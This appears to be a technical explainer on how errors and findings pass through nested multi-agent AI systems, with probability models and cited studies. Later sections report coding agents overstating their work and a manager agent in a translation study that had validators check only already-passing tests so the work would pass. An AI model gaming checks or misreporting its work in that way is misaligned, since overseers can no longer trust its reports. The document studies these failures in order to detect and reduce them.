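# Evaluating aggregation decisions in nested multi-agent AI systems

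## What a nested agent system is and what its middle layers decide

A nested agent system is a tree of AI agents. The agent at the top splits a task and hands out the parts. Some of the agents that receive a part split it again, then combine the results from below into one report for the level above. People build these systems for jobs that are too much for a single agent, such as searching a large codebase or answering a question whose evidence is spread across many web pages. They are harder to evaluate than a single agent because a mistake in the final answer may come from the agents that did the work or from the agents that combined the results.

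### Agents that delegate

A large language model by itself turns text into text. It becomes an agent when a program around it lets it act. The model outputs a request for a tool (a web search, a command, a file), the program runs the tool and adds the output to the model's input, and the model selects the next step. This cycle repeats until the model ends it. *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the agent loop; its defining feature is that the model, and not a fixed script, controls the order of the steps. An agent's trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and decisions in one run.

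Delegation is one more tool in that loop. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, delegates the parts to other agents and combines their reports. It writes a set of instructions for each part, called a brief, and the program starts a new agent on it. The agent that delegates is the parent and the new one is the child. The child works in its own loop and sends back a report, which may not match what it did. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, give three reasons for delegating: each child starts with a fresh context window (the limited stretch of text a model can take in at once), a large problem breaks into easier ones, and independent parts can run at the same time.

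A child can also have the delegation tool. A child that uses it becomes a sub-orchestrator, an orchestrator that works for a higher one. The root is the top orchestrator, which delivers the final answer, and the leaves are the agents at the bottom, which do their tasks without delegating. With one layer of delegation, the root reads reports by the leaves that did the work, but with two, it reads reports by sub-orchestrators that have read the leaves' reports.

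### The supplier example

Suppose a manufacturer asks a nested system which suppliers it should buy a component from. The root divides the question by region and briefs three sub-orchestrators, for the north, the south and the east. Each sub-orchestrator has three candidate suppliers and assigns each one to a separate leaf, which checks the supplier's prices, delivery record and safety certificate. The northern leaves check suppliers A, B and C, the southern leaves D, E and F, and the eastern leaves G, H and I. The system has thirteen agents in total. The nine leaves each send a report to their sub-orchestrator, and the three sub-orchestrators each send one to the root.

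Supplier B's safety certificate has expired. The leaf that checks B reports the certificate as valid, and the other eight leaves make no mistakes. The northern sub-orchestrator and the root never looked at the certificate, but their decisions now determine whether the manufacturer is advised to buy from B.

### Eight aggregation decisions

An aggregation decision is an orchestrator's choice about its children's reports. There are eight kinds, and the northern sub-orchestrator could face all eight with these three suppliers.

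| Decision | What the northern sub-orchestrator might do |
|---|---|
| Accept | Take "supplier B, certificate valid" as it stands and build on it |
| Reject | Throw the report on B out, because the certificate number in it belongs to another company |
| Select | Put A forward as the region's best candidate and leave B and C out |
| Merge | Fold the three checks into one account of the region |
| Settle a conflict | Choose between the leaf for B and the leaf for C, which came across a trade notice listing B's certificate as lapsed |
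| Ask for more work | Send the leaf for B back to look the certificate up in the issuer's register |
| Escalate | Tell the root that B's status is unclear and leave the question to it, or to a person |
| Stop | Judge that the three checks are enough and write the regional report |

The root has the same eight choices for its three regional reports. An orchestrator usually makes several of these choices in a single step. Accepting is the easiest to miss, because an orchestrator that copies a child's sentence into its own report has accepted that sentence even if it did not evaluate it.

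Developers already build these choices into their systems, under various names. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a generator-verifier loop in which one agent produces a draft and another either accepts it or rejects it with feedback. If the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds, the system escalates to a human or returns the best attempt with caveats. Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good, with no further criteria, will approve whatever it receives. A sample program from OpenAI assigns three agents to review a code change for correctness, security and missing tests, then instructs the system to reconcile duplicate or conflicting findings and return one prioritised review. That instruction requires merging, settling conflicts and selecting, but doesn't specify how to settle a conflict.

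Aggregation is distinct from decomposition and routing, which the same orchestrator usually also does. Decomposition is deciding what the parts of the task are. If the northern sub-orchestrator had overlooked a fourth supplier, no way of handling the three reports could have made up for it. Routing is deciding which agent gets which part, and a poor choice could send the certificate check to a leaf with no access to the issuer's register. Both happen before a report exists, and aggregation begins when one arrives. If the orchestrator then requests more work, it decomposes and routes again.

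Many current designs put decomposition, dispatch and synthesis inside one orchestrator, as Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *HTN-Orchestrate*. *Towards self-driving codebases*, by Lin, an engineer at the code editor company Cursor, describes problems with this approach in an early version of a system for building a web browser. One lead agent had to plan, do research, start workers, review their code, merge it and decide whether the job was done. The agent slept at random, would not assign more than a few narrow tasks, failed to merge workers' changes properly and declared the job complete too early. Lin blames the number of simultaneous roles, based on observing one project without a controlled comparison. Two of the symptoms, bad merges and early completion, are failures of aggregation by the lead agent, whose workers may have done their own parts well.

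### How current systems nest

Delegating to a single layer of child agents has been common for some time. In March, Willison (2026) described the pattern as widely supported among coding agents. Deeper trees are newer, and developers have not agreed on how many layers to allow.

Anthropic has repeatedly changed how deeply subagents can nest in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic (2026) first let subagents start other subagents in a release of 8–12 June, with chains capped at five levels. Six weeks later, it turned nesting off by default, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) lists as a breaking change. Anthropic's current documentation gives a default limit of three layers below the main conversation, which the user can change. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, confirmed this figure against the documentation on 12 November. The supplier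 tree needs two layers below the root, so it fits within the default limit. As an example of a good use of nesting, Anthropic describes a reviewer that starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds. A nested subagent runs on its parent's model by default, so if a user puts a cheap model in charge of a branch, every subagent below it also uses that model unless the user specifies otherwise.

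With the default settings it shipped with in June 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex would not have run the supplier tree. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the depth setting defaults to 1, which lets the root have children but stops those children from having any. OpenAI advises keeping this default because a broad instruction to delegate can lead to repeated fan-out, which uses tokens and time. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, allows deeper nesting by default. According to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, agents can delegate down to depth five, with up to five active children each. If no other limit applied, these settings would permit up to 3,125 leaves under one main agent.

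Cursor settled on a hierarchy of planners for its browser project. A root planner is responsible for the user's entire request. If the request can be divided, it creates subplanners, each fully responsible for one part, and these can create subplanners of their own. Workers at the bottom write the code, each in its own copy of the project and with no knowledge of the larger system. Lin reports a peak of about 1,000 commits (saved code changes) per hour and 10 million tool calls over a week.

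Cursor also removed some checks. An earlier design had a judge that decided whether the work was complete, but Lin's team removed it once agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to the end. The team also removed the integrator, an agent that inspected all work before it entered the project, because it became a bottleneck with hundreds of workers. The team accepted a small, steady rate of errors and proposed a repair pass before release. In a later Cursor system, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, a neutral agent resolves conflicting edits, so the planners no longer make one of the eight decisions. It is doubtful how far any of this carries over to other work, because code that does not compile produces an error the next agent will see, while a false line about a certificate produces no such signal.

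Gandhi and colleagues trained an agent that can call a function to launch a new copy of the same model on a subtask, and the copy can call the function too. The parent decides what to delegate, what form of answer to request, whether the children run in sequence or in parallel, and how to combine what they return. The researchers used a synthetic crafting game in which making one item requires first making others, and they capped the tree of agents at depth 6 during training and 12 during evaluation. The trained agents solved harder tasks than they had practised on by delegating up to 10 levels deep.

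Their training signal treats the levels separately. Every agent in the tree receives the reward

R = s + λ × (average of s over its direct children),

where s, between 0 and 1, measures success on an agent's own task and λ sets the weight of a bonus for delegating well. An agent with no children gets no bonus. Put the northern sub-orchestrator into this formula with λ = 0.4, the value Gandhi and colleagues used for questions about long documents. Two of its three leaves are right, so the bonus is 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27. If it catches the error about supplier B and its regional report is correct, it earns 1.27. If it passes the error on and its own task counts as failed, it earns 0.27. The leaves did equally well in both cases, and the whole difference comes from the aggregation decision. This works only where something can score the middle of the tree. For the long documents, Gandhi and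 colleagues had another language model judge the subtasks. When no such score is available, the method can fall back on the success of the root's task, and a sub-orchestrator then gets credit or blame for whatever happened above and beside it.

Deng and colleagues' system separates planning from dispatching workers. A planner builds a tree of subtasks and waits to split a task until the results it depends on have come in. Each lowest-level subtask goes to a local orchestrator, which at every step chooses to dispatch workers, wait, or finish. Under a fixed rule, a parent task writes its summary only after all its children have returned theirs. If the plan cannot resolve the question, the planner keeps the supported evidence and makes a new plan. The system answered 89.73% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, 2.45 percentage points more than a design with a single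 main agent on the same base model. This comparison measures the whole system and does not isolate how well the parents combined their children's summaries.

### What a parent sees of the work below

A parent usually sees a short report, not the trace. In Claude Code, the searches, files and command output stay in the child's context, and the parent receives only a summary. Claude Code saves the full transcripts in separate files and deletes them after 30 days by default. In OpenClaw, each parent receives announcements only from its direct children and combines their results before it reports to the level above. The root in the supplier example would therefore get a paragraph about the north. The trace of the leaf's search for B's certificate, which shows the page it opened and whether it misread the date or never looked for it, would stay two levels down.

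How much a parent can do with a report depends on what the report contains. If the report is only "Certificate valid", the northern sub-orchestrator has nothing to test. It could notice the contradiction in "Certificate valid, expired 3 March", and with a link it could check the document itself. In some designs, reports include more than a verdict. Cursor's workers send up a written handoff covering what they did, their concerns, and any deviations from the task. In Deng and colleagues' system, a local orchestrator returns a summary, references to the evidence, and a mark showing whether the subtask is resolved or still open. Tasks that depend on the subtask proceed either way, so the mark helps only if the agent that combines the results uses it.

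The brief matters a great deal because a child in Claude Code normally starts without the parent's conversation and works from the task message. Soldani recommends that every brief state the exact question, the sources and tools the child may use, the form of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. A northern sub-orchestrator that asked for the expiry date and the issuer's register entry would be more likely to notice the error than one that asked whether the certificate was valid.

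Parents don't always see only reports. OpenClaw gives its orchestrators a tool for reading session histories, and Cursor tried giving some reviewers a worker's full transcript and others only the output or only the codebase. A report can also skip a level. In some non-interactive Claude Code runs, a parent does not wait for a child running in the background, and if the child finishes after its parent, its report goes straight to the main conversation. Claude Code scans each final report before the parent reads it, but it looks for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings, so it would not catch a false statement about a certificate.

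### Three ways to test the tree

Leaf-only testing means scoring the lowest agents on their own tasks and inferring that the system works. Final-answer testing means scoring only what the root delivers. Level-by-level evaluation means scoring the leaves, the final answer, and each orchestrator's decisions given the reports it received.

For the supplier tree, leaf-only testing would find eight of nine checks correct and leave all four orchestrators unexamined. Final-answer testing would mark only the recommendation, which would be right if the root happened to prefer a southern supplier for its prices. Level-by-level evaluation would also score how the northern sub-orchestrator handled the line about supplier B. That score has to account for what the line contained. Accepting a bare "valid" with no way to check it may not be a mistake, and if it is, it is a different one from accepting a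 report that gave an expiry date in the past.

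## How a wrong report passes upward

If a leaf agent wrongly reports "supplier B, certificate valid", the northern sub-orchestrator may reject or correct the error, and if it doesn't, the root still can before the report reaches the manufacturer. A short calculation gives the probability that an error passes both agents, which varies greatly even when the leaf agents' score stays the same.

### A parent that needs every report

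Suppose a parent has b children, and each child's report is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The parent catches and repairs a share d of the wrong reports (its catch rate) and accepts the rest. It also makes its own mistake with probability a, for instance by miscopying a date while merging the reports. The parent needs all b reports, so a single uncaught error makes its own report wrong.

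A child's report does damage only if it is wrong and the parent misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − d). All b reports are harmless with probability (1 − p(1 − d))^b. The parent must also avoid adding an error, so

P(the parent's report is right) = (1 − a)(1 − p(1 − d))^b.

Subtract the result from 1 and it becomes the p of the next level up.

In the supplier tree, b is 3. Suppose the leaves are wrong 5% of the time (p = 0.05), each parent adds an error 2% of the time (a = 0.02), and the parents catch no wrong reports (d = 0). A regional report is then right with probability 0.98 × 0.95³, or about 0.84. The root combines three such reports, so its own report is right with probability 0.98 × 0.84³, or about 0.58. If every parent instead catches four wrong reports in five (d = 0.8), only 1% of the leaves' reports are wrong and missed, so the regional reports and the root's report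 are each right about 95% of the time.

| Catch rate d | One combining layer (3 leaves) | Two, as in the supplier tree (9 leaves) | Three (27 leaves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 58% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 85% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The leaves are right 95% of the time in every row.

The row for 0.8 stays flat because errors inherited from below shrink at each level. As long as errors are rare, each level multiplies the error rate from below by about b(1 − d). With three children and d = 0.8 the factor is 0.6, so what remains is mostly the parents' own 2%. With d = 0.5 the factor is 1.5, and each extra layer raises the error rate. The factor falls below 1 when the catch rate exceeds roughly 1 − 1/b, which is two thirds for three children and 80% for the five that OpenClaw allows by default. Wide trees therefore need better checking than narrow ones. Banu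 (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives a similar error-amplification theorem from the wiring diagram of an agent system and finds its qualitative predictions consistent with published benchmarks.

Where the checking happens also matters. If the sub-orchestrators catch 80% of errors and the root catches none, the root is right 84% of the time. If the rates are swapped, the root is right 89% of the time, because it can also catch mistakes the sub-orchestrators added. But this comparison overstates the benefit of checking at the root, which reads a paragraph about the north rather than the original reports. A leaf's error that looked odd in its original report may be impossible to notice once a sub-orchestrator has summarized it as part of "three certified suppliers".

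A root that recommends one supplier may not need all nine checks, in which case some errors are harmless and the formula is too pessimistic. The formula also has no term for findings lost when a parent rejects correct reports. Its weakest assumption is that errors are independent.

### Three children and a vote

A parent can also try to correct an error by taking a majority vote among leaves. The current supplier tree doesn't allow this because each leaf checks a different supplier. Suppose the manufacturer pays for three leaves to check only supplier B's certificate, and the northern sub-orchestrator goes with the majority. The answer is yes or no, so any two wrong leaves agree and form a majority.

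Exactly two of the three are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³, which adds up to 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.05 this is about 0.7%. But the agent that counts the votes can go wrong as well, perhaps by reading a hedged answer as a no. Let e be the probability that it reports the opposite of the majority. The outcome is wrong if the majority is wrong and the count is sound, or if the majority is right and the count fails:

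p′ = (1 − e)(3p² − 2p³) + e(1 − 3p² + 2p³) = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³).

With e = 0.02, the vote cuts the leaves' 5% error to 2.7%. A second layer that votes on three such results cuts it to 2.2%. With further layers, the error settles at about 2.1% and never falls below e.

John von Neumann studied this problem in machines built from unreliable parts. His lectures *Probabilistic Logics* start with a memory cell that misfires with a small probability ε at each cycle. The cell's advantage over a coin toss is multiplied by 1 − 2ε each cycle, so its content approaches pure chance. A chain of agents that each pass one yes-or-no answer to the next would decay in the same way. Von Neumann also notes that a machine's output can be no more reliable than its last component, which is why e is a floor in the formula above. His remedy used the three-way majority. According to *Noise Quantification and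 Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he had guessed that a remedy existed because animal brains perform long computations with noisy parts.

It works only if the voting step is good enough. Write the error as p = ½ − x, so that x is the margin over a coin toss. The voting formula then becomes

x′ = (1 − 2e)(3/2 − 2x²)x.

Voting can multiply a margin by at most 3/2, and errors in the voting step, which occur at rate e, multiply it by 1 − 2e. At e = 1/6 these two effects cancel except for the x² term, which always reduces the margin. When e is 1/6 or higher, every added layer therefore moves the error closer to one half, however accurate the leaves are. With e = 0.2, leaves that are wrong 5% of the time produce an error of 20% after one vote, 26% after two, 36% after five and 42% after ten. With e = 0.1, below the limit, the error settles at about 15%.

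The limit rises with the number of voters. With five children, a vote widens a small margin by a factor of up to 15/8, and the same calculation puts the limit at 7/30, or about 23%. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, gives a limit of about 8.9% for components with two inputs and credits Hajek and Weller with first establishing the threshold for components with three. These results concern formulas, which are circuits where each component has a single output wire, much as each agent in a tree reports to one parent.

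Agent trees today are usually a few layers deep, so most are far from the limit, and the first step is the more practical concern. At e = 0.2, a single vote over leaves with a 5% error gives a result with a 20% error, so the manufacturer would have done better to ask one leaf.

### Children that make the same mistake

Both formulas assume that errors are independent. Von Neumann made the same assumption for convenience but called dependence between faults "a good deal more realistic".

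*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the standard correction. If N agents are each right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between any two of them, the share of right answers among the N has variance

p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

When ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, and a majority of agents that are each right more often than not becomes nearly certain to be right. When ρ is positive, the variance never drops below p(1 − p)ρ. By this measure, a hundred children with ρ = 0.5 carry less information than two independent ones. Suppose the three leaves on supplier B's certificate act as a single agent half the time, for example because they all open the same outdated page, and otherwise err independently. The majority is then wrong 2.9% of the time instead of 0.7%, before the voting step adds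 any error.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are substantially more correlated between models that are individually accurate and between models that share a developer or base architecture. The correlation is often especially high in nested systems, since a nested subagent in Claude Code runs on its parent's model by default. This can affect d as well as the vote, because a parent with the same blind spots as its child will tend to miss the child's errors.

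Mixing models helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models selected for diversity with groups of matched capability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The reduction per 100 questions was 0.2 on TruthfulQA, 1.4 on WorldSense and 4.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam they also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100, because they left 5.5 more questions unanswered. For an orchestrator that can escalate, an unanswered question is usually better than a wrong answer, so the trade may be worthwhile.

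A parent can also pass the same mistake to all its children. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, tested what happens when a child inherits its parent's working notes, including a conclusion the parent has since replaced. The child always had the original evidence, which was enough to solve every task. When its context contained the current conclusion and 32 copies of the outdated one, Qwen3-1.7B scored 19 percentage points lower than it did without the notes. The 4B, 8B and 14B models of the same family did better with the notes than without them. When the researchers left only the outdated conclusion in the notes, the four models they tested, from 0.6B to 8B, followed it 69% to 97% of the time.

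These models are small by current standards, so the exact point at which the harm stops probably won't apply to larger models. The second result is more troubling for a tree, because a parent that has overlooked a correction cannot pass on the corrected note. Its three children would then return the same outdated answer, and the parent would receive matching reports. Claude Code normally starts a child without the parent's conversation, which keeps the error from spreading this way unless the parent writes the outdated conclusion into the brief.

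Researchers still disagree about whether stronger models defer less. Hu and Ramachandran found that more capable models relied less on outdated notes. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues the opposite for groups of agents that read one another's answers. It reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost nothing, while small ones kept more independence. Both findings can be true. A strong model that has a current note can compare it with the outdated one, but a strong model that reads another agent's fluent, mistaken argument may have nothing to check it against.

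### Reports that overstate the work

So far we have assumed a value for p. For a parent, p covers both the child's mistakes about the world and any false account the child gives of its own work.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents against the record of the work that came before each report. In 162 of them, or 37%, at least one claim about the agent's actions or results was false or went beyond what the record supported. Fifty-seven reports had three or more such claims.

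Yang and colleagues separately examined 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after users challenged them. Overstated success accounted for 69% of these claims, and outright invention was less common. In one case, an agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed to a branch and reported "Done", but the developer's pull request tracked a different branch. In another, an agent reported a fix as deployed and healthy, although the healthy service was still running the older version. A parent agent that saw the passing tests or the healthy service would have found real evidence that did not support the claim.

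The reports in this study went to developers, so 37% is not a measured p for a parent agent. An unfaithful claim may also concern something the parent doesn't use. But even if only one in seven of the reports with unfaithful claims misled a parent on a point that mattered, p would still be about 5%, the figure used in the supplier calculation.

Yang and colleagues also tested how well a model can find such claims. They gave GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, the report and the full record of the work (the trace), and it found 60% of the unfaithful claims. When they added a procedure based on their list of typical errors, it found 87%, with fewer false alarms. The model could read the trace in both tests. Most parents never see the trace, so a parent that has only the report would presumably do worse. Measuring d for an actual orchestrator requires a test of its decisions. Once a user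 challenged a claim, fixing the problem took 35 tool calls on average, and a formula in which a parent simply "catches and repairs" an error leaves out that work.

Children misreport failure as well as success. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, built a system of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents that translates programs from one programming language to another. A manager agent assigns work and reads the workers' status reports, and separate agents validate the code. The researchers sorted the ways in which a worker's status can differ from reality:

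| The worker reports | In fact | Fault | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | The work is incomplete or wrong | False completion | Validators run the tests and review the code; repeated false claims go to escalation |
| Blocked | It could continue | False blocking | The manager suggests a next step |
| More work needed | It is making no progress | Misjudged progress | The manager suggests a different approach |
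| Infeasible | An alternative exists | False infeasibility | The system always escalates |

The table classifies faults but does not count them. It adds to the formula by separating wrong reports that need different remedies. Tests can expose a false report of completion, but a false report of "blocked" leaves no finished work to test, so the manager has to judge it from the history of earlier attempts. If the manager accepts the false status, that part of the work is left out, which results in a missing finding rather than a false one.

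An error that a parent accepts may not become visible until much later. In *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 307 failures from ten workflows on Dify and Coze, platforms where users build agent systems by connecting steps in a diagram. For each failure, annotators looked for the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. In 32% of cases, the failure appeared at a different step, and in more than 10%, the two steps were separated by over 40% of the workflow's length. In one example, a user received a travel plan that ignored the time limit and had to trace the error back through seven dependencies to a planning agent whose prompt had omitted the limit.

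Two thirds of the failures appeared in the step where they began. When the cause lay in a step that handled logic and control, the kind most like an orchestrator's work, the failure appeared in a different step 45% of the time, compared with a third of the time overall. These workflows follow fixed diagrams, some with branches and some with loops, so the distance between a cause and its visible failure is not a count of levels in a tree. Ma and colleagues also tested automatic ways of finding the cause, which belong with attribution methods.

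### What team structure changes

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared team structures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and structure on six benchmarks, with the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. The models came from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5 families, which newer generations have since overtaken. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and cross-checks the results before combining them. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents.

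Kim and colleagues reported error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, with a single agent at 1. They estimated these figures from the text the agents produced, as a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures, so 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many errors. They put the ratio of failed tasks between teams and single agents at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply a ratio near 1.18 for independent teams (37.0% success against 46.6% for a single agent) and almost exactly 1 for centralised teams (46.3%).

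The amplification figures also did little to predict success once the researchers controlled for other team properties. Neither amplification's main effect (p = 0.66) nor its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.33) was statistically significant, though its interaction with the single agent's score was. Kim and colleagues attribute the differences between structures mainly to efficiency and overhead. The study therefore gives much stronger support to the ranking, in which joining reports unread is worst, than to the amplification figures themselves.

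Researchers can study propagation more directly through fault injection, where they introduce an error on purpose and observe what happens downstream. As *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains, many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to study by waiting for them. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) describes an experiment that inserted mistakes into some agents' responses and compared three structures, using six systems and four kinds of task. Teams with one agent above two others that talk to each other lost 5.5% of their performance. The other two structures were a one-way chain and a line of agents that talk in both directions; one lost 10.5% and the other 23.7%. The result favours having a parent, but the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the hierarchy has a single layer, so the experiment does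 not show what adding a second parent above the first would do.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted one false statement in the first agent's instructions and tracked the share of agents that had adopted it. In chain workflows, the share rose in steps as one agent after another adopted the error. In the accompanying model, an agent is more likely to adopt the error the more often its neighbours repeat it, and above a threshold a single planted error can spread rapidly. That threshold resembles the turning point in b(1 − d), except that the danger in a network comes from how many times an agent receives the same claim, rather than from how many reports a parent combines, as in a tree.

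### When the parent checks

The same studies provide good evidence that checking works. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the structures with some form of verification reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7% relative to a single agent, while independent teams increased them by 4.6%. The largest reduction was 31.4%, in financial analysis, where reports contain structured numbers that an orchestrator can compare.

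The reduction in errors also depended on the kind of error. Centralised teams reduced logical contradictions to 9.1%, from a baseline of 12.3 to 18.7%. Accumulated numerical errors fell proportionally less, from 20.9 to 24.1% down to 18.3%. This makes sense because a parent can see a contradiction in the report itself but often can't see a rounding error. A single value of d for an orchestrator therefore hides large differences between kinds of error. The northern sub-orchestrator might catch nearly every report that says "valid, expired 3 March" but almost no wrong report that says only "valid".

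Checking takes extra turns. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns per task, against 7.2 for a single agent, which left each agent less of the matched budget for reasoning. In relative terms, they scored 81% higher than a single agent in financial analysis and 50% lower on a planning game whose steps depend on one another. In a smaller comparison on web research, strong children under a weak orchestrator did better than weak children under a strong one in all three model families. Lowering p may sometimes be a better use of money than raising d, at least with one layer, where the orchestrator has no parent to pass its own errors to.

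Dedicated checkers can do more. In the 2024 fault-injection experiment, the researchers let every agent challenge the others' outputs and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. In the best case, these measures recovered 96.4% of the errors made by the faulty agents. According to Banu's analysis, when an action needs a second approval, the protection depends on how correlated the two approvers' errors are. In the supplier example, a second agent that reads the same report about supplier B adds little protection.

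Wang and colleagues' translation system gives the clearest practical case. Its validators compiled the code, ran the tests, and looked for cheating such as hard-coded answers. In one run they found a test missing from the test program, an omission that would have let a false completion through. All six translated programs passed every test the system had been given, but they passed between 62% and 92% of unseen tests. The validators had caught the errors their tests could reveal, and the programs were reported upward as finished with the remaining errors still in them.

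The researchers designed the system on the assumption that the manager is reliable, but on the largest program it was not. They had switched off the method that normally splits a translation into small steps, to see how much it contributed. On the first attempt, a worker ran the original program instead of translating it. After the system caught this, the manager eventually declared the task too complex and gave up. The researchers then removed its option to give up and tried again. This time the manager told the validators to check only the tests that already passed. The work passed under the fixed rules governing the order of the steps because a validation had taken place. A second manager, started fresh to double-check the result, did the same. At that point the translation passed 50 of its 83 tests.

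## How correct findings are lost on the way up

Suppose the leaf that checks supplier B correctly reports this time that the certificate has expired. The northern sub-orchestrator then tells the root only that B has the lowest prices in the region and has delivered on time for three years. Both statements are true. The root recommends B, and the manufacturer buys from a supplier without a valid certificate. A reviewer who checked each line of the regional report against the leaves' reports would find support for all of them.

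This failure shows up in retention, the share of correct, relevant child findings that survive into the parent's report. It doesn't show up in the catch rate, because there was no wrong report to catch. A parent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. It catches many errors but loses correct findings if it throws out everything doubtful, and it keeps every correct finding but catches no errors if it copies everything upward.

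### A model of retention

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) models how many findings reach the root. A task needs N separate findings, such as retrieved facts or test results. An agent that receives b items writes one summary, and each item survives into it with probability r(b), independently of the others. A finding reaches the final answer only if it survives every summary on its path, and the yield is the expected number of findings that do.

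Suppose r(b) = 1/b, as if every summary had room for one item. With nine findings in three groups of three, each finding survives two summaries with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so on average one reaches the top. A single agent that reads all nine keeps each with probability 1/9, so the average is again one. He proves that every tree gives the same result, however large or lopsided. If b children each send up one finding on average and the parent keeps 1/b of what it receives, the parent also sends up one on average.

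Agents in practice keep more than 1/b. He assumes that retention falls as a power of the number of items:

r(b) = C × b^(−s).

C is the chance that an agent keeps an item when there is only one, and s, the crowding exponent, sets how fast that chance falls as items compete for space. In a regular tree with k tiers, N = b^k, so a finding survives every tier with probability r(b)^k = C^k × N^(−s). Multiplying by N gives a yield of C^k × N^(1−s), in which b no longer appears. Crowding therefore reduces the yield by the same factor, N^(−s), however the tree divides the work, while each tier multiplies the yield by C, which cannot exceed 1.

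Every tier after the first also needs a brief, which the child may misunderstand. If m is the chance that a brief is understood, the yield becomes

Y = C^k × m^(k−1) × N^(1−s).

The tiers include the agents at the bottom, since a leaf that reads web pages also summarises them. An agent working alone is one tier, and the supplier tree has three. He's estimates are C = 0.571, m = 0.939 and s = 0.34, which give these yields:

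| Tiers | Example | Survive out of 100 | Survive out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One agent working alone | 12 | 55 |
| 2 | A root with one layer of children | 6.4 | 29 |
| 3 | The supplier tree | 3.4 | 16 |

Crowding causes most of the losses. On its own, it would leave about 21 of 100 findings in every row. Each extra tier then removes 46% of what remains.

### Where the three numbers come from

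He ran no new experiments and took all three numbers from recorded runs. The crowding exponent, s, comes from 600 traces of a research agent that searches the web and then opens some of the pages it finds. For each of 98,768 search results, He recorded how many others the agent had already collected and whether it ever used the new one. The analysis compared only results that arrived when the agent had a similar number of chances left to open a page. With 6 to 12 chances left, the agent used 11% of the results that arrived when it had already collected 5 to 15 others, and 3% of those that arrived when it had collected 250 or more. Two other ways of estimating s from the same traces gave about 0.4.

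C comes from the same agent. In 57% of the 550 cases where a search returned exactly one result, the agent mentioned the page's address or the distinctive words of its title in its next turn.

To estimate m, He used 1,012 traces from five multi-agent frameworks. Annotators had already marked whether coordination between agents broke down at any point in each run. Runs with more handoffs broke down more often, and the size of that increase implies that about one brief in 16 is misunderstood. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one framework. The estimate probably also exaggerates the loss, because failing runs tend to contain extra handoffs and the formula treats everything below a misunderstood brief as lost.

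In 29 of 292 software builds (9.9%) in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the orchestrator never passed on a detail that it had and its coding agent needed. Most of these builds were for compliance review, where they scored 0.18 on average and the other builds scored 0.44. The 9.9% doesn't conflict with the rate of one brief in 16, because it is a rate per build and a build can involve several briefs.

### Search results and commissioned reports

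C accounts for most of the loss at each tier, and it is the least convincing of the three numbers. An agent that receives one search result and doesn't mention it may have correctly judged the page useless. He acknowledges that such cases count as losses. A parent reading its own child's report is in a different position because it asked for the contents. If parents kept 90% of single relevant findings, an extra tier would lose about 15% of findings instead of 46%, and the supplier tree would deliver 13 findings out of 100 instead of 3.4.

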